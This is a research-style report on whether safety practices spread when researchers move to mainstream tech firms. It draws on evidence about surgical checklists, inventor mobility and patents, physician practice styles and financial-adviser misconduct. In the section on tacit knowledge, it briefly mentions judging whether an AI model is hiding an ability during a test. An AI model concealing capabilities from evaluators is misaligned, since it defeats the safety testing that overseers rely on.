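# Do safety practices spread through industry when researchers move to mainstream tech firms?

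## What it means for a safety practice to spread

A safety practice is a repeated way of working meant to prevent harm. Diffusion is the spread of such a practice from one organisation to others over time. A practice might spread when people who know it change jobs. When a researcher leaves an AI safety team for a mainstream tech firm (a large technology company such as Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, whose main business is not AI safety), the firm may begin to work more safely because of that person.

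Safety practices probably do spread sometimes when researchers move to mainstream tech firms, but less often than the number of moves would suggest. People carry know-how that documents leave out. But practices also spread through publications, free tools, industry bodies and law without anyone changing jobs, and a company that hires a safety researcher may not let that person change anything. There is little direct evidence on AI safety staff, so much of the answer rests on evidence about inventors, surgeons and programmers, whose work may be a poor guide to AI.

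Under this definition, a safety practice must be repeated. One example is running an analysis program over all new code to catch security flaws before customers receive it. In medicine, an operating team can stop before the first cut and confirm aloud who the patient is and what they are about to do. In AI, a developer can run a dangerous-capability evaluation before release to test whether a model could give serious help with harm, such as building weapons or attacking computer systems. An observer could check on any given day whether the staff did these things. Repairing one bug is not a safety practice, and neither is a statement that a company takes safety seriously.

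### Adoption, implementation and effect

In this report, a company adopts a practice when it announces the practice or writes it into its rules, and implements it when its staff carry it out. The practice has an effect when it reduces harm. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* gave this field its name, defined adoption as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", as quoted by EBSCO, a research database company, which is closer to implementation. The definition used here is more practical for studying companies, because outsiders can usually see the announcement and little else.

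Sociologists call a gap between these levels decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds. In a policy–practice gap, staff do not follow the organisation's rule. In a means–ends gap, staff follow the rule, but it does little for the goal. Bromley and Powell thought the means–ends gap was more common and more consequential, since organisations that cannot tell whether an activity works tend to add structure, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

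The surgical safety checklist shows how hard it can be to tell which gap is present. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its introduction in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 consecutive surgical patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

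Haynes and colleagues also measured implementation by tracking six of the checklist's steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. These hospitals had volunteered, and they had a full-time data collector on site and visits from the lead investigators, yet staff still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten. The six steps also do not explain all of the improvement in outcomes. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff completed all six for 94% of patients in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That drop may be due to team briefings, which nobody could measure, or to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know that someone is studying them. The improvement was no smaller where there was no observer in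 the room, but those teams filled in the data sheets themselves, so they also knew about the study.

Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of publication, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide came to use the surgical safety checklist or express interest in it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports these figures and examines what happened when a whole province adopted the checklist. Ontario's health ministry had ordered hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues compared a three-month period before each hospital started using a checklist with a three-month period after, leaving a gap of three months on either side of the start date. The study covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The risk of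 death, adjusted for differences between the patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The 95% confidence interval for the Ontario estimate runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out a near-halving of deaths like the one in the 2009 study, but is consistent with a modest benefit. The patients also differed: about 60% of the Ontario procedures were day cases, against roughly 10% in the 2009 study's eight hospitals. But the fall in deaths among Ontario's inpatients alone (1.71% to 1.58%) was still not significant. The fall in the 2009 study's richer hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not significant either. Most of that study's drop in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries, which had more deaths to prevent.

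A gap between policy and practice would explain the Ontario result. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first quarter and at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial that The Hospitalist excerpted under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and only the patients with a complete checklist had lower odds of dying. Urbach and colleagues, who cite the Dutch figures, warn that selection probably explains much of that pattern (a team in a desperate emergency may well skip the form). Ontario's ministry did not require team training before reporting began, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some educational programme.

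The other explanation is that the checklist does less than the 2009 study implied, even when people use it well. Some people who had promoted the checklist in Canada, and so had a stake in the matter, rejected this. In a reply carried by Longwoods, a health-care publisher, they said they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions" of the Ontario study. Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced a checklist, with no comparison group of hospitals that went without one, so a general trend or some other change could have distorted either result. Without independent observation in Ontario's operating rooms, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

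It seems clear that a count of hospitals with a checklist would have shown full adoption in Ontario. Similarly, an AI company establishes adoption by publishing a frontier safety policy, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards.

### How practices travel

A practice can reach a new organisation through people, publications and tools, industry bodies, or law. The Ontario checklist spread by all four routes. The publication was the 2009 article. The Canadian Patient Safety Institute, whose role was roughly that of an industry body among competing firms, supplied the version chosen by 79 of the 92 hospitals that sent in a copy. The reporting order carried government authority. One of the Canadian physicians who wrote the reply in Longwoods, and who had helped lead the Toronto arm of the original study, crossed the country many times to help hospitals in every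 province start using the checklist.

These routes convey different things. A document can convey the checklist's 19 items, but it is worse at conveying tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down, such as how to get an impatient surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse. This is the main reason to think that an employee's move from one firm (the source firm) to another (the receiving firm) might matter even when every manual is public.

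Organisations also copy one another for reasons that have little to do with know-how. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercion comes from governments and others whose approval an organisation needs. Imitation happens when managers who do not know what works copy a firm that seems to know. Professional norms come from shared training and ideas of competent work. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes one scene behind the theory: Powell used to watch colourfully dressed students hurry into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out looking like businesspeople.

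Hiring fits most naturally under professional norms, and DiMaggio and Powell counted the movement of staff among the important ways innovations spread between competitors. But in their theory, all three pressures can produce matching practices in firms that have never exchanged an employee, whether or not the practices work. So if two AI companies run similar tests, one may have hired from the other, or both may have read the same paper or feared the same regulator.

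Safety practices are also at a disadvantage because they are preventive. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) observed that preventive innovations ask people to act now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and that they spread rather slowly, in part because the reward is delayed. In general, Rogers held, an innovation spreads faster when people see it as better than what they have, compatible with their needs, simple, easy to try out, and visible in its results. Prevention does badly on the first of these and worse on the last, because often nobody can point to the accident that was avoided.

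In 2014, for example, software developers found a flaw dating from 1991 in the X server, a basic part of many computers' graphical display. The flaw could let an ordinary user take full control of some systems. A free analysis program caught it, and several older tools could have caught it years earlier if anyone had run them. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) describes this case and examines what distinguishes developers who use such tools, based on a survey of people at 14 companies and on five mailing lists. Believing that security is important predicted use, but the strongest predictor was being able to see one's peers using the tools.

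This gives some reason to hope that a newcomer with good habits will influence nearby colleagues, but the survey only measured a correlation in what developers reported about themselves. At a company that already requires security tools, developers will see many colleagues using them, whoever introduced the practice. Witschey and colleagues also had to recruit most of their frequent users from mailing lists devoted to the tools.

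In Rogers's account, preventive practices usually spread slowly, but the checklist was in place across Ontario within about two years. Perhaps hospitals could see the benefit in advance from the 2009 death rates, and public reporting exposed any that held out. However, the speed of adoption does not show how well hospitals used the checklist.

### Four tests of whether a hire caused a change

Suppose a tech firm hires a safety researcher from a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models), and six months later the firm starts running dangerous-capability evaluations. The timing alone doesn't show that the hire led to the evaluations. Economists who study inventors face the same problem. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) examines whether firms make more use of an inventor's earlier patents after hiring the inventor, and its method suggests four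 tests for whether a hire spread a safety practice.

The first is timing. The change has to come after the person arrives, and it must not already have been under way. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring firms were citing their future recruits' patents more than comparable patents even before the move. A study that covered only the years after the hire would have credited the recruit with an interest the firm already had.

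Then there has to be a comparison firm, similar to the first, that made no such hire. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group:

effect = (after − before, at the firm that hired) − (after − before, at the comparison firm)

Suppose the firm that hired a researcher goes from testing 20% of its models before release to testing 70%, while a similar firm that didn't hire one goes from 20% to 50% over the same period. Testing rose by 50 percentage points at the first firm and 30 at the second, so the estimated effect of the hire is 20 points. This calculation assumes that testing would have risen by the same amount at both firms without the hire, which is more plausible when the data cover thousands of patents than when they cover a handful of AI companies.

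The third test is a traceable link from the person to the practice. Patent citations provide one, though it is imperfect because patent examiners add many of them. Safety work has no equivalent. The nearest substitutes would be a policy the recruit drafted, a testing tool the recruit built or brought in, or colleagues' accounts of who proposed what. Similarity between the old and new employers' procedures is weaker evidence, because the old employer's procedure may have been public.

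The last test is to exclude common causes. A new law, a scandal or a promise to a government can lead a firm both to hire safety staff and to change its practices. In Ontario, 37 of the 101 hospitals began using the checklist in April 2010, the first month that the public figures covered. If one of them had recruited a checklist enthusiast that March, the recruit would have seemed to cause the change. The common cause can also be a decision within the firm. Singh and Agrawal point out that a company may recruit in a field because it has already decided to move into it, and they concede that their own design does not fully remove this problem. Removing it would take something close to random assignment of recruits to firms.

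Few cases in AI are likely to pass all four tests, but a hire can still matter in a case that fails the last one. For example, a law may require a company to test its models when none of its employees know how to do it well. A researcher the company then hires might be the reason the testing is good, even though the company adopted it because of the law.

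## How much knowledge moves with an employee

Long before anyone measured it, economists argued that people carry knowledge between firms. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow noted that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so a firm that sells a discovery may turn its customer into a competitor. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the discovery either, because using it reveals part of it and employees leave. "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information," Arrow wrote. He thought legal rights could be only a partial barrier, because it is hard to define one item of information sharply enough to tell it from similar ones.

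A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one firm gets from knowledge that another firm produced and did not sell to it. Arrow argued that spillovers weaken the incentive to pay for research, but that once the knowledge exists, society does best if everyone can use it. The benefit of wide use probably matters more for safety practices, since few companies make their money by being the only one that tests its products properly.

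Arrow did not estimate how much knowledge travels this way. Researchers used patents to estimate it because they needed records that tracked both people and ideas.

### Following inventors through patents

A patent lists its inventors, the firm that owns it and the earlier patents it cites. If an engineer's name appears on Firm A's patents in 1985 and on Firm B's in 1989, the engineer has presumably changed jobs. If Firm B then cites Firm A's patents unusually often, some of Firm A's knowledge has probably moved too.

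The early studies applied this method to semiconductors, where firms patent heavily. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) followed the holders of major patents. It found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread within those regions. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) looked at engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. These engineers built on their former employers' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there.

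Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003), in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility*, studied 74 semiconductor start-ups founded in the 1980s and found 121 cases of an inventor joining one from another chip firm. They counted how often the start-ups cited each firm's patents between 1990 and 1995. Their estimate implies that each move was associated with about 43% more citations to the inventor's former firm, after controlling for location, technology and how often the start-ups as a group cited that firm. Formal alliances between firms had no clear effect on average.

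The link was stronger when the two firms worked on different technologies, and it reversed when the firms were very similar. Rosenkopf and Almeida suspected that a firm hiring from a close rival is careful about what it patents because it fears a lawsuit over confidentiality. If so, the reversal mostly reflects how firms patent rather than how much they learn. But a firm may also have less to learn from a similar rival, in which case a safety researcher would bring more to a mainstream tech firm than to another frontier AI company.

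Not every industry showed the pattern. *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows* (Dindaroğlu, 2014) cites a study of liquid-crystal displays by Stolpe (2002), who found no relation between inventors' moves and the flow of knowledge. Stolpe's explanation was that most of the important knowledge in that field could be written down. The same may hold for a safety test whose developers have published the method and code.

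The semiconductor studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they compare firms or patents with one another and do not follow the same patent from before a move to after it. This tends to exaggerate the effect of hiring. A good idea attracts both citations and job offers for its inventor, so citations and hires will go together even if hiring changes nothing. A firm's decision to enter a new field can also cause both. Rosenkopf and Almeida knew that some start-ups might have been citing a firm before they hired from it. They checked five randomly chosen start-ups, found one possible case and assumed that the problem was uncommon, but so small a check is weak evidence. They asked future researchers to use data that followed firms over time.

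### Citations before and after a move

Singh and Agrawal started with single-inventor patents from 1981 to 1990 and kept the 3,976 whose inventor later appeared at another firm, between the third and tenth year after the application. They paired each with a control patent from the same year and technology class, by a lone inventor at a different firm who showed no sign of moving. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of the next 12 years.

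Before the move, the hiring firm cited a future recruit's patent 0.0140 times a year on average. Afterwards it did so 0.0396 times. For a thousand such patents, that is a rise from 14 citations a year to about 40. Citations to the control patents barely changed, going from 0.0051 to 0.0061. The difference-in-differences estimate from these averages is:

(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

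Singh and Agrawal preferred a regression that compares each patent with its own earlier record and adjusts for the patent's age and the calendar year. It gave 0.0283 extra citations per patent per year, an average rise of 202% from the starting rate of 0.0140. The simple change from 0.0140 to 0.0396 is a rise of 183%. In the version they published in 2011, the headline figure is 219% instead of 202%.

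They also ran the older cross-sectional comparison on the same patents to see how large its error would have been. In the years after the move, the recruits' patents received 0.0356 more citations a year than the control patents. A comparable estimate that accounted for the gap before the move was 0.0251, so the cross-sectional comparison overstated the effect by about two-fifths.

In this sample, citations to the recruits' patents had begun to rise slowly in the two years before the move, which suggests that some of the increase was already under way. Singh and Agrawal therefore built a second sample with stricter matching, in which recruits' patents and controls also had similar citation counts before the move and inventors with similar track records. This left 2,543 pairs. The early rise disappeared, and the estimated effect was 0.0296, almost the same as in the first sample.

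The absolute number is a better guide here than the percentage, which looks enormous because the starting point is close to zero. In the stricter sample, the hiring firms had cited the recruits' patents only 0.0022 times a year before the move, so an effect of the same size would be a rise of more than 1,300%. In the original sample, the hiring firm did not cite the patent at all in about 98% of cases in any given year.

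Part of the increase might not reflect new use of the idea, either. Rosenkopf and Almeida mention that American law requires patent applicants to list any relevant earlier work they know of. Recruits know their own patents, so when they file at a new firm, they may have to cite work that the firm's other inventors would not have cited, even if it had influenced those inventors just as much.

### Who uses the recruit's ideas

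A firm might use a newcomer's ideas more because its staff have learned them, or only because the newcomer keeps working on them. To separate the two, Singh and Agrawal repeated their estimate in the stricter sample, first leaving out every patent on which the recruit was an inventor, and then also leaving out patents by people who had previously shared a patent with the recruit. The total effect of 0.0296 fell to 0.0161 and then to 0.0095. For a thousand patents the yearly gain therefore breaks down like this:

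- 13.5 extra citations (46%) came from the recruit's own later patents.
- 6.6 (22%) came from the recruit's collaborators.
- 9.5 (32%) came from everyone else at the firm.

Singh and Agrawal found that almost half of what looked like firms learning from new employees was those employees continuing their own work. This split probably understates how much colleagues learned, because if a recruit and new colleagues filed a patent together, they counted its citations of the recruit's earlier work as the recruit's own, even though the colleagues must have learned something too.

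One would expect the recruit to matter less over time, as colleagues learn what the recruit knows. The table shows the extra citations per thousand patents per year, calculated from Singh and Agrawal's estimates for each two-year period after the move.

| Years after the move | Total | By the recruit | By collaborators | By others | Recruit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 37.8 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 48% |
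| 3–4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 43% |
| 7–8 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 9–10 | 15.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 17% |

The recruit's share barely changed for six years and was still more than a third after eight. The last row is less reliable because far fewer patents have data that long after a move. The collaborators' share grew over the first six years while everyone else's shrank. Some of this is relabelling, since a colleague who files a patent with the recruit counts as a collaborator from then on. But it also fits the idea that know-how passes mainly between people who work on something together, rather than spreading through a company on its own.

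Singh and Agrawal attribute the slow spread to the time teaching takes. Inventors share what they know until the effort outweighs the personal benefit, and a busy specialist may reach that point early. Doing the job oneself is often quicker than showing someone else how.

Singh and Agrawal did not measure what happens when a recruit leaves again, but they quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that whether an organisation keeps what it has learned "depends on what people leave behind them when they depart". On their figures, a firm whose recruit left after two years could lose roughly half of the yearly gain in its use of the recruit's earlier inventions, and perhaps more if the remaining inventors still needed help. By the sixth year, a good part of that use came from collaborators who might stay. If safety work behaves similarly, a company where one newcomer designs and runs all the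 dangerous-capability evaluations could stop running them when that person resigns. That would be less likely if the newcomer had run the same evaluations with five colleagues.

### What hiring does for productivity

Citations show that a firm used an idea, but not whether it benefited. Some economists have looked for benefits directly in output, wages or share prices.

One of the larger estimates comes from Norway. According to Dindaroğlu's survey of the literature, Balsvik (2011) found that workers who moved from a multinational to a domestic firm contributed 20 to 25% more to its productivity than workers without that experience. Multinationals might teach their staff better methods that they take with them. They might also hire more capable people to begin with, and it is hard to separate these two explanations by comparing groups of workers.

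Even a real gain from a new employee's knowledge need not be a spillover if somebody paid for that knowledge. Møen made this argument, also with Norwegian data, in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (2005). If engineers expect to sell their know-how to a later employer, they should accept lower pay while they acquire it. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) reports that Møen found scientists who chose a research-intensive career earned 6% less in their first year. The first employer therefore recovers some of its costs through lower wages, so at least part of the knowledge that leaves has been paid for.

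That mechanism depends on the next employer wanting the knowledge. A firm will pay extra for someone who can make its chips faster, but it is less clear that it will pay extra for someone who knows when a product should not go on sale. If it won't, neither the engineer nor the first employer has this reason to invest in that knowledge.

Dindaroğlu's own study estimated the value of mobility to American manufacturers, using the rate at which scientific and technical staff changed jobs in each firm's state and industry. When the state's rate was one percentage point higher, a firm with average access to other firms' knowledge gained up to 6.5% in market value from that knowledge. But mobility also lowered market value, presumably because the firm's own people and ideas left, and for the average firm the two effects roughly cancelled out. A one-standard-deviation rise in mobility accounted for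 up to 18% of the total value of spillovers. This suggests that much of what firms learn from each other arrives by other routes, although the study measured market value rather than how many practices firms adopted.

Koike-Mori, Maruyama and Okumura (2024) had better records of who worked where. In *Inventor Mobility, Knowledge Diffusion, and Growth*, they linked German patents to social security data, which show each inventor's employers. They measured a workplace's knowledge by its patents. That knowledge grew faster over the next three to five years when a larger share of the workplace's inventors had come from workplaces with more knowledge. The result was in the same direction when they used an instrumental variable, a technique meant to isolate hiring that does not stem from a firm's own prospects.

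Koike-Mori and colleagues also found that many inventors moved to less productive workplaces, whereas workers in general tend to move to more productive ones. Inventors' wages also rose more than other workers' when they changed jobs. Both findings make sense if less productive firms pay a premium for newcomers' knowledge, and the wage finding fits Møen's view that the labor market puts a price on know-how.

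A hire can also matter because it attracts other recruits. Business Insider's *Here's Why Hiring A Star Performer Lifts Up An Entire Organization* describes research by Agrawal, with John McHale and Alexander Oettl, on 255 departments of evolutionary biology between 1980 and 2008. After a star scientist arrived, a department's output rose by 54% on average compared with departments that had not hired one. The star helped attract other strong recruits, and the star's own papers were not the main reason for the increase. A well-known safety researcher might do the same for a tech company, and counting only that person's own work would then miss much of the effect. However, universities usually hire stars when they are already investing in a department, so some of those recruits might have come anyway.

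### Knowledge that flows back

A firm that loses an employee can also learn from the move. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, again studied semiconductor firms and found that firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. The departed employees cannot have brought that knowledge in person, so it probably spread through continued contact with their old colleagues. The old employer also has a reason to watch what its former engineers do next.

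ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* describes a similar pattern on a larger scale among pharmaceutical companies. It summarises a study that combined interviews with data on scientists' moves. The managers interviewed worried about leaks when scientists left for competitors, but said former colleagues also gave them a point of contact. After a move, the old and new employers were more likely to start a joint research programme or form an alliance. The chance of an alliance was up to twice as high when the scientist was highly productive. Licensing deals showed no such effect, perhaps because they transfer a finished invention and need less trust.

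If this carries over to AI, a safety researcher who leaves a frontier AI company for a large tech firm could send useful knowledge back to the AI company, such as how to run evaluations across hundreds of products. The move could also make it easier for the two companies to start working together on safety. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The chip and drug companies had commercial reasons to keep talking, and a researcher who left after a quarrel over safety may have few friends left in management, though probably more among former teammates.

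### From inventions to safety practices

Patents record technical ideas that a firm expects to profit from. Safety practices can be expensive and slow the receiving firm down, as when a dangerous-capability evaluation delays a release. A firm that is eager to use a recruit's circuit design may not want to adopt the same recruit's views on testing. The 202% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for safety practices than to a forecast, at least where the practice hinders the product. The patent evidence may be a better guide where a practice also saves money, as catching a software flaw before customers find it often does.

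The way firms choose recruits widens the gap. Singh and Agrawal note that their estimate of the effect of hiring covers only inventors whom firms chose to hire, presumably because they wanted those inventors' ideas. The effect would probably be smaller for an inventor picked at random. A tech firm can hire a safety researcher for other reasons, such as skill at training large models, and so acquire safety knowledge it wasn't looking for.

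Hiring may matter more for safety work than patent citations suggest. Rosenkopf and Almeida acknowledged that patents capture only knowledge that someone has written down. They thought tacit knowledge might follow similar paths but could not show it. People convey tacit knowledge better than documents do, and some safety knowledge is tacit. For example, it is hard to explain in a manual how to judge whether a model is hiding an ability during a test.

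But know-how of this sort is often spread across a group. Palomeras and Melero studied inventors at IBM and found that those whose knowledge complemented that of other inventors were less likely to leave. They reasoned that such knowledge is worth less to a new employer, who might have to hire the whole team to make full use of it. Safety testing is often done in teams too. One person may know which dangers to look for, another how to build the test, and a third how to get a model to perform at its best on it. A company that hires only one of them still has to find or train people to do the rest.

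## Whether newcomers keep their habits or take on those of the new firm

Patent citations record where an idea went, but a safety practice also depends on what people do. Someone has to run the test every time, even in the week before a launch, when people would rather skip it. A researcher who always ran it at one company may stop at another where nobody else runs it, or may continue, and colleagues may start doing the same.

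Nobody appears to have measured whether AI safety staff keep their habits when they change firms. Economists have measured something similar for heart doctors and financial advisers, and the results seem at first to conflict. Doctors who move largely adopt local practices, whereas financial advisers pick up bad habits from colleagues who arrive from another firm.

### Heart doctors who moved

American doctors treat similar patients very differently depending on where they work. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, examined how much of this difference comes from the doctors and how much from the places by studying cardiologists who moved between regions. The study looked at how often heart attack patients received cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. After a move, a doctor with fixed habits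 would keep using the procedure at the old rate, while one who followed local custom would switch to the new region's rate.

Molitor's result fits in one line:

change in the doctor's rate = θ × (destination rate − origin rate)

The two rates on the right are the shares of heart attack patients who get the procedure in each region, and θ (theta) is the fraction of the gap between them that the doctor closes. A θ of 0 would mean that doctors keep their old habits entirely, and a θ of 1 would mean that they drop them entirely. Molitor found that θ was between 0.6 and 0.8 in the first year and did not drift further after that.

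Suppose doctors catheterise 40% of heart attack patients in one region and 50% in another. A typical cardiologist who moves from the first to the second will go from 40% to between 46% and 48% within a year, and stay there. The doctor keeps part of the old habit, which leaves the rate 2 to 4 points below the new region's. A doctor moving the other way would drop from 50% to between 42% and 44%.

The design holds up well when checked against how doctors practised before they moved. Those who started in the same region and later left for very different ones had practised alike. If enthusiasts for the procedure had been seeking out regions that used it heavily, they would already have stood out from their colleagues. The doctors who stayed behind or went elsewhere also serve as a comparison group.

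But θ combines several things that might affect a doctor's conduct. A new hospital may have different colleagues and customs, and also more or fewer rooms equipped for catheterisation. A doctor may use the procedure less because the hospital lacks the rooms for it, without having changed any habit.

This may explain why doctors in general adapt less than Molitor's cardiologists did. In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) used the insurance claims of Americans over 65 from 1998 to 2013 to measure how much care doctors of all specialties gave or ordered per patient. Doctors who moved closed only about 40% of the gap between their old region and the new one, so by this measure they kept more than half of their old habits. Among cardiologists, they agreed with Molitor that surroundings mattered more than the doctor, and suggested that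 the need for special facilities might be the reason.

Much of a safety researcher's work also depends on things the employer controls, such as access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them, which would make the researcher more like the cardiologist than the average doctor. But a researcher whose main habit is writing down what could go wrong before starting a project might keep it up anywhere, because it requires no equipment.

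*Providers, peers and patients* (Avdic, Ivets and colleagues, 2023), a Swedish study, tried to separate the influence of colleagues from that of the hospital. It looked at which stents (small mesh tubes that hold blocked arteries open) cardiologists chose when they changed hospitals. Chance partly determines which cardiologists work on the same day, so the researchers could see how a doctor's choices varied with the colleagues present. The cardiologists adapted quickly after moving, and the hospital and the colleagues contributed equally to the change.

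I would be natural to ask whether the patients were any worse off.

Avdic and colleagues found that treatment costs and complications barely changed, but the movers made more decision errors. The working-paper version of *Providers, Peers and Patients* had reported little change in errors either, and an earlier abstract, *Go your own way?*, gave colleagues as the main influence. All three versions report the same speed of adaptation, so that finding deserves more trust than the equal split or the rise in errors.

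Other work on doctors supports the idea that colleagues affect how they treat patients even when the equipment stays the same. *Radiating influence?* (Van Empel, Avdic and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Doyle and Staiger of doctors who switched groups within a hospital. Those who joined a group that treated patients more intensively immediately began to do the same, and those who joined a less intensive group cut back.

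Van Empel and coauthors used more than 200,000 patient records from 2008 to 2013 to study how much radiation 175 Swedish cardiologists used when imaging the heart's arteries. More radiation gives a clearer picture but can harm patients and staff, and doctors have few guidelines on how to balance the two. To isolate the influence of colleagues, the researchers used the emergency heart attacks those colleagues happened to treat on call the week before, which shifted the doses they used. When colleagues' average dose rose by one standard deviation, a doctor's own dose rose by 0.7. A more conventional estimate, which adjusted for differences between doctors, periods and patients, gave only 0.17, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

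The influence lasted only for the week the doctors worked together. Van Empel and colleagues concluded that the doctors were probably conforming, or responding to pressure, rather than learning. That would help explain why movers adapt so quickly, because part of what looked like personal habit was the influence of their colleagues. It also suggests that a safety researcher could change how colleagues work while present but have no lasting effect on them after moving to another team.

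### Financial advisers who got new colleagues

Studies of people who change jobs show how a workplace affects newcomers. Research on how newcomers affect a workplace must account for the fact that people choose where they work. Dishonest advisers may seek out dishonest firms, for example, which would make the two look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, got around this by studying mergers. For example, a firm with offices in Boston and Chicago might merge with another firm in the same two cities, combining the two offices in each city. The Boston advisers would then work beside people with a record of misconduct, while the Chicago advisers would get new colleagues with clean records. Both groups would belong to the same firm and have gone through the same merger, and neither would have picked its new colleagues. If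 misconduct then rose more in Boston, the new colleagues would be a likely cause.

Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) defines misconduct as customer complaints that the adviser settled for at least $10,000 or lost in arbitration. Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case leads to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues.

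The absolute risk remained small. In a 2015 draft, Dimmock and colleagues found a rise of 38% and reported that 1.80% of the advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 37% rise would increase an adviser's chance of committing fraud from 1.8% to about 2.5%.

In the draft, the researchers simulated assigning advisers to random branches of their firm 5,000 times, and the real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the simulated ones. The result also held when they compared only branches of the same firm in the same county. Advisers from the buying firm and the acquired firm were affected to a similar degree, which is evidence against the idea that the acquired advisers had just moved into offices with laxer rules.

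That last result also helps reconcile the findings on advisers with those on doctors. In both settings, people became more like those around them. A cardiologist who moves is usually outnumbered, so the newcomer does most of the adjusting. In the average merger, however, 128 advisers from the acquired firm met 184 from the buyer across 12 branches, or roughly 11 people meeting 15 at each, so the newcomers were a large part of the new environment.

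The draft by Dimmock and colleagues opens with the story of Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage. According to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street attracts chop shops 20 years after 'Wolf'*, Stratton and its founder, Jordan Belfort, the subject of the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*, defrauded investors of more than $200 million. After regulators expelled the firm from the industry, many of its brokers found jobs at other firms. Dimmock and colleagues write that the brokers' new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds.

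They offer this as an anecdote, with no figures, and it would fail most of the tests for whether a hire caused a change. A firm willing to recruit from Stratton may already have been dishonest. Barry Goldsmith, a former head of enforcement at the brokers' regulator, said in InvestmentNews' *How many more wolves are left on Wall Street?* that bad firms were then clustered on Long Island, which made it easier for rogue brokers to move between them. Those brokers would not have had to teach their new colleagues to be dishonest.

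Some of the methods lasted, however. Twenty years after Stratton, more than 40 current and former brokers told InvestmentNews about veterans of defunct boiler rooms (offices that use high-pressure phone calls to sell dubious shares) who still used decades-old scripts. A script is easy to take to a new firm and teach, and brokers could earn commissions with it from the first day.

### Whether bad conduct spreads more easily than good

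Dimmock and Gerken believe that people learn bad behaviour from colleagues more easily than good behaviour. Gerken told a radio interviewer, in Ben-Achour's *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (2018), that he and his co-authors saw little improvement when a bad employee joined a good environment: "They kind of keep their stripes". Will Felps and Terence Mitchell similarly say of work teams, in the University of Washington's *Rotten to the core* (2007), that one bad member can spoil a group but one or two good members cannot repair it, partly because people do not expect bad behaviour and so pay more attention to it.

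If this is right, a careful recruit would do little for a careless company. But the merger data support this claim less strongly than they support the finding that colleagues matter. The 37% is a difference between advisers who met colleagues with a bad record and advisers who met colleagues with a better one. Suppose the rates are 2.5% and 1.8%. Bad colleagues may have raised the first group's rate from 1.8%, good colleagues may have lowered the second group's rate from 2.5%, or both. The main comparison doesn't show which happened, and the 2015 draft has no separate test of good influence.

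There was also little room to observe improvement, because only 1.14% of the advisers had committed fraud in the three years before the merger. Those who had were far more likely to offend afterwards, at 15.19% against 1.65% for the rest. This shows that misconduct persists in individuals, as Gerken said, but not how many of them would have reoffended among worse colleagues. Complaints are also a poor measure of good influence, since there is no complaint to record when an adviser talks a colleague out of a bad sale.

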